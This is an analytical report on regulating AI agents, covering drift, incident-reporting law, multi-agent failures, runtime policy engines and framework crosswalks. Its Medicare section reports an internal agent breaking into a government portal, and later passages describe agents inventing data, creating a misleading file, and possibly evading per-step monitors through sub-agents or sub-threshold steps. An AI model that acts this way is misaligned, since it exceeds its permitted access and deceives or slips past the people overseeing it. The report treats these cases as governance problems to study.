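The agent's rule against distant applicants is an example of behavioural drift, a gradual change in how an agent acts after release. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements, so nobody may put them on the EU market. They exclude adaptation that the vendor foresaw and tested, such as choosing from a documented list of tools. They treat continued training on usage data separately, as a possible substantial modification. They are concerned with drift that is harder to see, such as when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or its memory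 slowly changes how it works.

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A vendor must be able to show that its agent still meets the requirements after release.
2. Some agents change in ways their vendors can't distinguish from normal variation between runs.
3. A vendor that can't tell whether its agent has changed can't show that it still complies.

The Act supports the first premise well. Article 15's requirements apply throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system to evaluate whether it still complies. But these duties concern compliance, and an agent can change its behaviour without breaking any requirement. Nannini and colleagues want vendors to keep replayable versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules. A vendor could argue that, for some requirements, it is enough to monitor outcomes such as error rates and rejection rates for different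 groups.

Monitoring outcomes can be slow. Suppose the agent's rejection rate for applicants over 50 rises from 75% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need data on about 1,100 applicants over 50 from before the change and another 1,100 from after it. If 40 people over 50 apply each working day, the later group takes more than five weeks to collect, and the agent rejects about 55 extra people in that time. The employer might have found the new rule on the first day by checking a saved copy of the agent's memory.

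The evidence for the second premise is thinner. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's study of multi-agent systems, which found that drift is measurable but doesn't progress steadily. Measurable drift is not untraceable, although a vendor without the researchers' tools may still miss it. The paper doesn't estimate how many commercial agents drift in this way. Vendors can prevent much of it by keeping the model version and tool list fixed and clearing the memory when each vacancy closes.

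The third premise is easy to accept because it comes close to defining "untraceable". The conclusion therefore holds for a fairly narrow group, mainly agents with lasting memory and open-ended tools whose vendors keep no usable record of either. The paper implies that other agents can comply, since it sets out minimum measures: regular snapshots of the agent's state, monitoring against the behaviour originally assessed, automatic alerts, and a written procedure for deciding whether Article 3(23) applies. It adds that there are no validated ways yet to evaluate drift in multi-agent systems, so a vendor of such a system could take all these measures and still have no reliable baseline.

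The requirements for the recruitment agent did not apply in April 2026 and still don't, although Nannini and colleagues describe them as "currently" binding. Vendors have a year to build the monitoring.

The paper also identifies a mismatch with older product law, which relies on a separate event such as a software update followed by a new release. An agent that changes gradually inside one employer's systems has no new release. The AI Act addresses part of this problem, since Article 43(4) applies even when the current deployer keeps using the modified system, but it is still difficult to say when a gradual change became substantial.

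### Incident duties compared

The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do after a serious incident. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for recruitment, and even one discriminatory rejection might count because the wording sets no minimum scale.

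The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The 15 days can also run from the day the deployer learns of it. If an employer using the system waits two weeks to pass on a complaint, the provider could have only one day left to report, so their contract should require immediate notice. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

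The deadline falls to two days for a "widespread infringement". If a faulty update made the agent discriminate against applicants in three member states at once, the vendor might have to meet this deadline, probably before it understood the fault. The Act allows an incomplete first report. During its investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A vendor whose agent has learned a bad rule should stop the agent and save its memory before deleting anything.

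artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the July amendment didn't move it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that put recruitment agents in this category don't apply until December 2027. In practice the recruitment vendor has no Article 73 duty yet.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

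Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security. The duty also covers products already on sale. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. Nannini and colleagues think this law covers agents more naturally than other EU product rules do because it includes standalone software. A recruitment agent that runs purely as a web service may still fall outside it.

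California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Its incident-reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases such a risk.

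| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office where it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
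| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
| California's frontier-model law | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU and UK data protection law | Controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
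| NIST and Singapore frameworks | Whoever the organisation's own policy names | No fixed deadline |

The data protection deadline is the most important one for the employer today. If hidden text in a CV made the agent email other candidates' details to a stranger, the employer would normally have 72 hours to notify the authority.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how a single event can fall outside all of these duties. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released in November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

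OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. When Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

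Article 73 would not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The agent was an internal system researching medical spending, which is not a listed high-risk use, and the incident took place outside the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began in September, concerns weaknesses in a manufacturer's own products, but the weakness here was in the Australian portal. California's law covers OpenAI as a developer, but nobody was killed or injured, and a breach of a statistics portal is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

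Article 55 is the closest fit. If it covered the incident, the code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. OpenAI could argue that the research exemption applied, that the breach wasn't serious, or that the breach had no effect in the EU. The Commission's position on the RubyGems incident weakens the first argument, but the third is stronger for an intrusion confined to Australia. Even a timely report would have gone to Brussels, and Article 55 didn't require OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

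Australian law had the opposite weakness, because its reporting duties fell mainly on the organisations that suffer attacks. Services Australia would have had to notify people of a serious breach of their personal information, but there was apparently no such breach. Protiviti (2026) describes another duty, which gives companies 72 hours to report a ransom payment, but nobody had demanded a ransom.

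OpenAI's notice to Services Australia therefore seems to have been largely voluntary. According to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI notifies organisations when it identifies potential effects on their systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two of the incidents in its October disclosure until months later, although it rated both critical.

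Every deadline in the table starts when a company learns of an incident, so late discovery delays the report. Up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have brought the report forward by two weeks. Faster detection, which depends on monitoring agents while they run, could have saved much more time.

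The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nevertheless presents mandatory reporting as settled. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027. To cover a case like this one, the legislation would have to apply to a foreign developer that was only testing its agent and had no Australian customer for it.

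## Harm that builds up over many steps or agents

The agent in the Medicare case broke into a portal, and anyone who read its log could identify the step where it went wrong. An agent can also cause a data breach through a series of steps, each of which a reviewer would accept.

Suppose the employer works with an outside recruitment agency, and a recruiter asks the agent to update the agency on the accounts post. The agent, which also books interview rooms, reads a candidate's request for a room without stairs. It then writes a summary of the candidates' progress, which mentions that candidate's disability, and emails it to the agency. The agent had permission to read the request, write summaries and email the agency, so every step passed its check. But nobody at the employer decided to tell the agency about a candidate's health, and the employer has probably breached data protection law.

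*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists the potential for harm from a combination of authorised actions among the properties that separate agents from plain language models. The usual controls don't prevent this kind of harm well. The employer could take away the agent's email permission, but then the agent couldn't do its job. A filter that searches outgoing emails for bank details or identity numbers wouldn't flag a sentence about stairs.

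### Judging a step by the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a rule for agents must account for what the agent has already done. In their model, each step of an execution path has a type, an input and an output. A call to the language model is "stochastic" because the same input can produce different outputs. A call to a tool, such as a database query, is "deterministic". Handing work to another agent is "composite" because that agent then produces its own path.

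A policy in their framework is a function, π(A, P, s\*, Σ), whose result is a number from 0 to 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the next step would break the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- P is the path so far.
- s\* is the step the agent proposes, with its type and input but no output, since it hasn't happened yet.
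- Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents, for example of which agents have opened which kinds of data.

The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later. Separate software (the paper calls it a policy engine) calculates the number before each of the agent's steps, then allows the step, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

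One of the paper's sample policies covers data leaks. The organisation rates the sensitivity of its data, here from 0 to 10. If the proposed step sends anything outside the organisation, the score is the highest rating of any data the agent has handled during the task, divided by 10. For any other step the score is 0. Suppose the job advertisement is rated 1 and the access request is rated 9.

| Proposed step | Ordinary permission check | Leak policy |
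|---|---|---|
| Read the job advertisement | Allowed | 0 |
| Read the candidate's access request | Allowed | 0 |
| Write the summary | Allowed | 0 |
| Email the summary to the agency | Allowed | 0.9 |

If the agent had never opened the access request, the same email would score 0.1. The permission check gives the same result for both emails because it uses only the agent's identity and the type of step.

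The engine combines the scores of all policies into one: v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ). Suppose the employer also has a policy whose score rises with the length of the path and reaches 1 after 20 steps. After three steps this policy's score is 0.15, so the email's combined score is 1 − (0.1 × 0.85), or about 0.92. If the employer blocks everything above 0.8, the email won't be sent.

### What a path rule cannot judge

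The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. The scores are real probabilities only if about nine in ten emails that score 0.9 break the policy. Checking this takes a large collection of paths that people have already judged, and Kaptein and colleagues say none exists at the necessary scale. Kyvvu's software treats the scores as severity ratings.

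The sample leak policy is also crude because it depends on what the agent has opened and ignores what the email contains. Once the agent has read the access request, a harmless confirmation to another candidate in the same task would also score 0.9. A recruitment agent's work is mostly reading confidential applications and writing to outsiders, so this policy would stop most of it. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested, which tracks where a file's contents came from, is better suited.

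Combining scores also means that the engine may block a step that no single policy would have blocked. For example, twenty policies that each give a low score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64. The formula combines the scores as if the policies were independent, although several may be triggered by the same fact.

Some violations never appear as separate steps. If the agent writes and runs a script that reads the request and sends the email, the engine may detect only one step. An agent could also, in principle, learn how the scoring works and keep each step below the threshold. The paper considered this unlikely for agents in March 2026, but that judgment looks less safe after laboratories disclosed incidents later that year in which agents worked around restrictions.

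A path rule can also require one step before another, such as comparing email addresses before relying on an old file. As with an alert for mismatched addresses, someone has to think of the rule first. The engine only confirms that the comparison took place, not whether the rejection that follows is fair.

### Errors that pass from one agent to another

If the vendor splits the work among several agents, one agent's mistake becomes another's starting point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original fault and found a median of five recorded hops between the fault and the first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the belief was then acted on. In 72 of the runs, the system still delivered an answer, so the person who set the task may not have noticed a problem. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed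 runs contained evidence against the mistake that no agent used. The recruitment agent's case also contained unused evidence of a mistake, because the email address on file 88 didn't match the application.

Other agents often fail to catch such mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to initial mistakes than to failures of repair, checking and agreement. Both papers looked only at failures, so they show how errors spread but not how often an ordinary system fails.

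*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an extreme case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

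A common remedy is to have several agents do the same work and accept the answer most of them give. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this as a way to make systems reliable. It works best when the agents make different mistakes, but Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, though the agents in AI Village already came from different companies.

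Repetition makes a false claim more convincing. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the agents adopted it. In its model, an agent's chance of adopting the error rises with each neighbour that repeats it. If each of three neighbours has a 30% chance of convincing the agent, its chance of adopting the error is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that more capable models give more persuasive reasons for their errors and correct one another less.

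Results depend a good deal on how the agents are connected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements in 260 configurations, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A central coordinator improved results on financial analysis by 80.8%, but on a planning task in which each step limits the next, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. These multiples come from the records of the runs and don't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

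The planning task was a game, so it is only a rough guide to recruitment. Still, Kim and colleagues' results give a vendor good reason to compare its chain of agents with a single agent before selling the chain. The results also make it hard to defend a rule based only on the number of agents.

Researchers disagree about how far testing each agent separately can help. Reid and colleagues say that multi-agent failures can't be broken down by agent, so an organisation has to test the assembled system over many rounds. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results with the layout of the system to predict which systems spread errors more. If the method works for commercial products, a vendor could use it to rule out bad layouts with little effort, but would still have to test the whole chain because the method predicts only relative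 risk.

Most of this evidence comes from single runs. Only about 6% of the research that Chu classified covers attacks that build up over many sessions or lie dormant, and that operate at the level of several agents, their wider ecosystem or their governance. One person did the classification, but the gap is large enough that some errors wouldn't close it.

### When no agent sees the whole

The two-agent design for the recruitment system looked attractive because dividing data among agents limits what any one of them can leak. But with the data divided, no agent can tell what other information its answer will be combined with.

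*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios. Each agent had a table that was harmless by itself. One might link customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might link products to health conditions. An attacking agent questioned the agents in turn and combined their answers to work out, for example, who was worried about heart disease. Other scenarios used the same method for harmless purposes, so that agents couldn't score well by refusing everything.

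| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive questions refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Reasoning about what the questioner might want | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing past questions and answers, with a veto for each agent | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The researchers invented the data and gave the attacker a correct plan, so a real attacker would probably do worse. The experiment is more useful for comparing defences. IMDA advises organisations to limit the memory that agents share, yet the best compromise in this experiment depended on sharing. Patil and colleagues had the agents share only their past exchanges, not their tables. An employer could do the same, but would then need to protect the exchanges too.

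### Agents that create agents

Some agents can start other agents and give them part of a task, which can defeat a path rule. Suppose the recruitment agent creates a sub-agent, which opens the access request and returns a summary. The recruitment agent then emails the summary to the agency. Its own path contains a delegation and an email but no sensitive file, so the leak policy gives a low score. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest sensitivity rating should carry over from the sub-agent's path to the parent's. They leave open whether the sub-agent's violations should also count against the parent.

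An agent may also get around its own limits by asking a better-equipped agent for help. Security engineers call the helper a "confused deputy" because it assumes the request is authorised and uses its own permissions to carry it out. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each handover and checking it again before every sensitive action. Sub-agents can keep running after their parent has stopped, so an organisation can also give each one a fixed lifespan and cap the number that run at once.

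These measures require an organisation to know which agents it has. IMDA notes that current login systems assume a single individual and work poorly for agents that create other agents. It advises issuing every agent's identity from a central system and removing identities that are no longer needed.

### Agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may work under shared rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no common authority. A company can misjudge which of these applies. For example, an employer may build a scheduling agent to deal with people and think it controls the whole system, until job candidates start sending personal agents to negotiate for them.

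Agents at different companies can cause harm together even when none of them makes an error. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. In recruitment, two employers' agents could similarly follow each other's salary offers and gradually stop competing. Neither employer's policy engine would detect this, because its shared record covers only that employer's agents.

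The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, avoids some of this by allowing agents built into a supplier's software to act only within that supplier's own products by default. This is practical for a large company, but it loses much of the usefulness of connected agents and doesn't cover agents that customers bring.

### What the frameworks ask of a chain of agents

Singapore's framework covers this kind of harm in the most detail. IMDA discusses agents that interpret the same instruction differently, agents with conflicting goals, and agents that multiply without central control. Conflicting goals might, for example, lead a customer support agent to offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks them. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

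It recommends mapping how untrusted data could move through the whole system and testing the agents both separately and together, including what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one. It also recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure city. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes head office and books from the wrong airport, but if it is a form with an empty field, the agent stops and asks. Forms help less against false information, and one would still have passed on the number of the wrong file.

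NIST's main framework doesn't treat a chain of agents as a single unit to assess. It calls for tests in conditions similar to actual use, and an organisation is free to test complete runs of several agents, but nothing in the framework prompts it to. A company that assessed each agent separately could reasonably believe it had followed the framework. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) goes further and argues that the framework's approach to testing suits fixed outputs and can't validate a system that chooses its own steps. This is too strong, because the framework leaves room for testing complete runs.

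| Framework | What it offers for a chain of agents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Named multi-agent risks, structured messages, joint tests | Binding force; a way to test with another company's agents |
| EU AI Act | Risk management and monitoring for high-risk systems, including their interaction with other AI systems | A responsible party for a chain of independent systems |
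| NIST's main framework | General functions that an organisation can apply to a whole chain | A reason to treat the chain as the thing to assess |
| UK data protection and equality law | Liability for the result, however many steps led to it | Rules on how agents interact |

### Whether the law has a gap

Osmond and Jego believe the AI Act can't handle agents properly. The Act relies on a system's intended purpose and on misuse that its provider can reasonably foresee, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so they think its developer can't foresee them. They also say the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility when a deployer builds an agent around another company's model and connects it to a live database. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more modestly that agents widen the existing gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers each know.

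The Act partly answers this by defining reasonably foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risk of such misuse, and Article 72 requires their monitoring to analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant. A company that builds a new agent and puts it into service under its own name, like the deployer in Osmond and Jego's example, is arguably that agent's provider.

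A provider also doesn't have to foresee every step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about. The paper argues that agents expose a serious legal gap and promotes its authors' own system to fill it, but its point about foreseeability is sound and applies well to risk management. The recruitment vendor can't predict which file its agent will open on a given day, but it can easily predict that an agent that reads health details and sends emails may one day include those details in an email.

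For a vendor that sells the whole chain as a high-risk product, the general duties already cover harm that builds up over steps, but the vendor lacks detail on how to meet them. An office agent outside the high-risk category could leak the same information in the same three steps, but its provider would have no risk-management duty under the Act, although data protection law would still apply.

The duties are weakest where independent companies' agents interact. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. If two employers' agents end up offering the same low salaries, each vendor can argue that it had no control over the other's agent. Competition law may not help either, because it usually requires some form of coordination between companies, which is hard to prove when two agents merely react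 to each other. A job platform that both agents use might be best placed to notice, since it can see both sets of offers, but none of the four frameworks specifically requires it to check for matching low offers.

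## How crosswalks are made and what they can show

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. It is supposed to show where an employer that uses the recruitment agent in the EU, the US, Singapore and the UK could reuse work instead of assessing the agent four times. For example, a record kept for Singapore's framework might also help the employer follow NIST's. Most published crosswalks for AI show less than this, because they list pairs of related provisions without explaining how they are related.

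### Making a crosswalk

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe NIST's official method for making crosswalks. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects.

The mapper starts by writing down who will use the table and why, which kinds of provision it compares, in which direction, and how complete it has to be. The employer might write that its compliance staff want to know which evidence from NIST's framework will help them under Article 14 of the AI Act. The direction matters because a working stop button is good evidence that an organisation can deactivate its agent, but a written procedure for deactivating the agent is poor evidence that it has a working stop button.

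Next, the mapper chooses the unit of text to compare. NIST's security catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with many controls. Comparing families is quick, but almost any two frameworks match at that level, since both will have something on access and incidents. Smaller units make the table more useful but take far longer to compare, because a document with 10 broad ideas may contain 1,000 detailed ones. For a statute, a single duty is a sensible unit. Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, so a single row for the whole article would hide the stop function among the other four.

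The mapper then matches the units and labels each relation. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table that includes every faint connection is no use to anyone. One of their sets of labels comes from set theory:

| Label | Meaning | Example with two logging rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Both require a log of payments |
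| Subset | B contains all of A and more | A covers payments; B covers payments and emails |
| Superset | A contains all of B and more | A covers payments and emails; B covers payments |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has something extra | A covers payments and emails; B covers payments and deletions |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing | A covers payments; B requires staff training |

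A label also needs a stated basis, because it can mislead without one. The basis can be the wording, the meaning or the result of carrying out the two provisions. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST provisions on identities and credentials, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The provisions only intersect when compared by wording, but when compared by meaning they are equal if both documents use the two words for the same people. Otherwise, one may be a subset of the other.

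Finally, the mapper records the reason for each label and asks other experts to review a sample before completing the table, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.

The set labels do not include one for contradiction. If one rule required an agent to keep a record and another required it to delete the same record, a mapper could only label the rules as intersecting. NIST has other labels for showing whether one provision helps to achieve another, and these include "contrary" for provisions that contradict each other in some respect. They are the better choice for finding conflicts. NIST uses the term "concept crosswalk" only for a table with no labels, and most AI crosswalks are of this kind.

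### The crosswalks between NIST and Singapore

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that connect its AI framework to other documents. Governments, standards committees and companies supplied most of them. Japan's AI safety institute, for example, compared the framework's terms and concepts with those in the Japanese business guidelines, and Microsoft supplied a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately and doesn't advertise a product. The only entry on the EU AI Act dates from January 2023 and covers the proposal, not the adopted law. The list has no entry for Singapore's framework for agents.

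The two Singapore entries concern AI Verify instead, a testing framework for AI in general. NIST (2023) published the first in October 2023, and according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, it was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another government. The crosswalk works at the level of NIST's 19 categories, and some of its rows are very broad. The category on evaluating AI systems for trustworthiness, for instance, matches provisions under eleven of AI Verify's headings. The codes were also hard to interpret without the checklist, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) printed the checklist's text beside them.

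The second crosswalk, which IMDA supplied and NIST (2025) lists action by action, is much more detailed. It assigns one or more AI Verify codes to each of 212 suggested actions from NIST's supplement on generative AI. Only one of the 212 is mapped to AI Verify's section on human agency and oversight, and none is mapped to the section on reproducibility, where companies are asked to log a model's inputs and outputs. The mapper probably filed related actions under headings such as safety and accountability, but the table doesn't include reasons that would confirm this. An employer that relied on the table could easily conclude that the two frameworks barely overlap on oversight or logging.

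The one row on oversight is a good match. It pairs a NIST action on monitoring how often people override the system with an AI Verify check that uses nearly the same words, apparently because Singapore revised its checklist with NIST's supplement in mind.

A crosswalk also becomes outdated when either document changes. The 2023 table maps NIST's categories on third-party risk to AI Verify's provision 9.5. In the current edition of IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, 9.5 covers internal governance, while suppliers are covered in 9.7 and third-party models in 9.9. NIST's document may change too, because the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the table has a row for NIST's category on that subject in the workforce. If NIST deletes the category, the row will no longer have a NIST entry, though Singapore's fairness checks will stay in force.

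The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, said the first crosswalk would let companies use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks, but NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that either document fully covers the other. NIST's warning fits the tables better, because a company that completes every matched check in AI Verify has done something relevant to NIST's actions but can't learn from an unlabelled table how much is left to do.

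### Profiles and certification schemes for agents

Several newer schemes start with agents and claim links to more than one framework. It helps to know who made them, because a long list of matched frameworks is also a selling point.

*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) maps Canadian federal and provincial rules onto NIST's four functions. The scheme grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026, partly because of new threats to agents. Etemad works for Scitus Solutions, the company behind the scheme, and demonstrates it with invented scenarios, so whether it saves real organisations any work is still unknown. Its purpose is sensible, though, because a company that operates across Canada faces five regimes, and separate assessments repeat much of the same work.

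Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, go in the opposite direction and assign security schemes to three of NIST's functions. Map gets a method for finding threats to multi-agent systems, Measure two methods for rating and prioritising risks, and Manage a guide to simulated attacks. Several of the paper's contributors work with OWASP, the security organisation behind one of the rating methods. The paper also claims that its public ledger of agent registrations and governance events supports the AI Act's logging duty in Article 12. The ledger would not fully meet that duty, because it might show that the employer had registered the recruitment agent but not that the agent had opened another candidate's file.

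*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) maps a set of release checks to the AI Act, NIST's framework and a family of engineering standards on ethics. The checks cover performance and legal compliance, and they include limits on carbon and water use. The paper describes how the checks will be evaluated but does not yet evaluate them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile in early 2026 that applies NIST's functions to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that insures agents, launched a commercial certification standard, AIUC-1, in 2025 and publishes crosswalks from it to the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests, since it pays when an agent fails, but it also has reason to make its certificate look as widely useful as possible. None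 of these schemes is a harmonised standard, so a certificate gives a vendor no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### Stopping an agent

One row, worked through by hand, shows what a crosswalk can and can't carry over. The EU provision in this row is Article 14(4)(e), on the stop function. NIST's MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to replace, disengage or deactivate a system. Singapore's advice is spread across IMDA's framework for agents.

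| | Article 14(4)(e) | MANAGE 2.4 | IMDA's framework for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required action | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Replace, disengage or deactivate the system | Stop the workflow and escalate it; take the agent offline; consider ending it and using a fallback |
| Trigger | The overseer's judgement | Results inconsistent with intended use | Alerts, such as attempted unauthorised access, or a malfunction |
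| Addressee | The provider, who must give the deployer a system that people can stop | Any organisation that adopts the framework | The organisation that deploys the agent |
| Force | Binding; from December 2027 for recruitment systems | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Proof | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | The organisation decides | The organisation decides, with advice to keep logs and audit them |

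All three texts call for an organisation to be able to stop an agent that is going wrong, but each also includes something the others lack. Only the EU text mentions a safe state. NIST's includes permanently replacing the system, which a stop button doesn't do. IMDA's also calls for serious alerts to halt the agent until a person has reviewed the problem, so software may stop the agent before anyone notices the problem. The right label for each pair is therefore "intersects with".

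Two designs show the difference. In the first, the employer can stop the recruitment agent only by having a named manager cancel its account. This could satisfy NIST's MANAGE 2.4, because the manager is responsible and the mechanism works. But cancelling the account might leave a manager's calendar slot reserved for a candidate who never gets the invitation, and the vendor would have difficulty showing that this is a safe state. In the second, the vendor supplies an excellent stop button, but nobody at the employer knows whose job it is to press it. The vendor may have met Article 14(4)(e), but the employer has not followed MANAGE 2.4.

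The second design would also put the employer in breach of Article 26 once the high-risk duties apply, because deployers must assign oversight to competent people. A row that listed only Article 14(4)(e) wouldn't show this. NIST covers the job in one sentence, but legislators divided it between two articles and two companies. A useful crosswalk would match MANAGE 2.4 to both articles and name the company responsible for each.

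The proof a check requires is the detail most easily lost in a crosswalk. In the 2025 crosswalk, NIST's four suggested actions under MANAGE 2.4 map to two AI Verify checks. The actions on telling people about a shutdown and on setting criteria for one map to check 9.4.1, and those on escalating and fixing incidents map to 9.5.4. For 9.4.1, IMDA asks for a manual on deactivating the model and a plan for informing those affected, and the manual itself is the evidence. An employer could therefore mark the check as complete even if nobody has ever used the shutdown mechanism the manual describes.

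One design could satisfy all three provisions in the table. A recruiter or a serious alert triggers the stop, the system refuses new tool calls, software finishes or cancels any incomplete booking, and a named person decides whether to restart the agent or replace it. The vendor tests this process and documents the result. A description like this is more useful to an employer than the three matched codes.

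### Why two overlaps do not combine

If one crosswalk maps the EU AI Act to NIST's framework and another maps NIST's framework to Singapore's AI Verify, a company might hope to combine them to compare the AI Act with AI Verify without reading either text.

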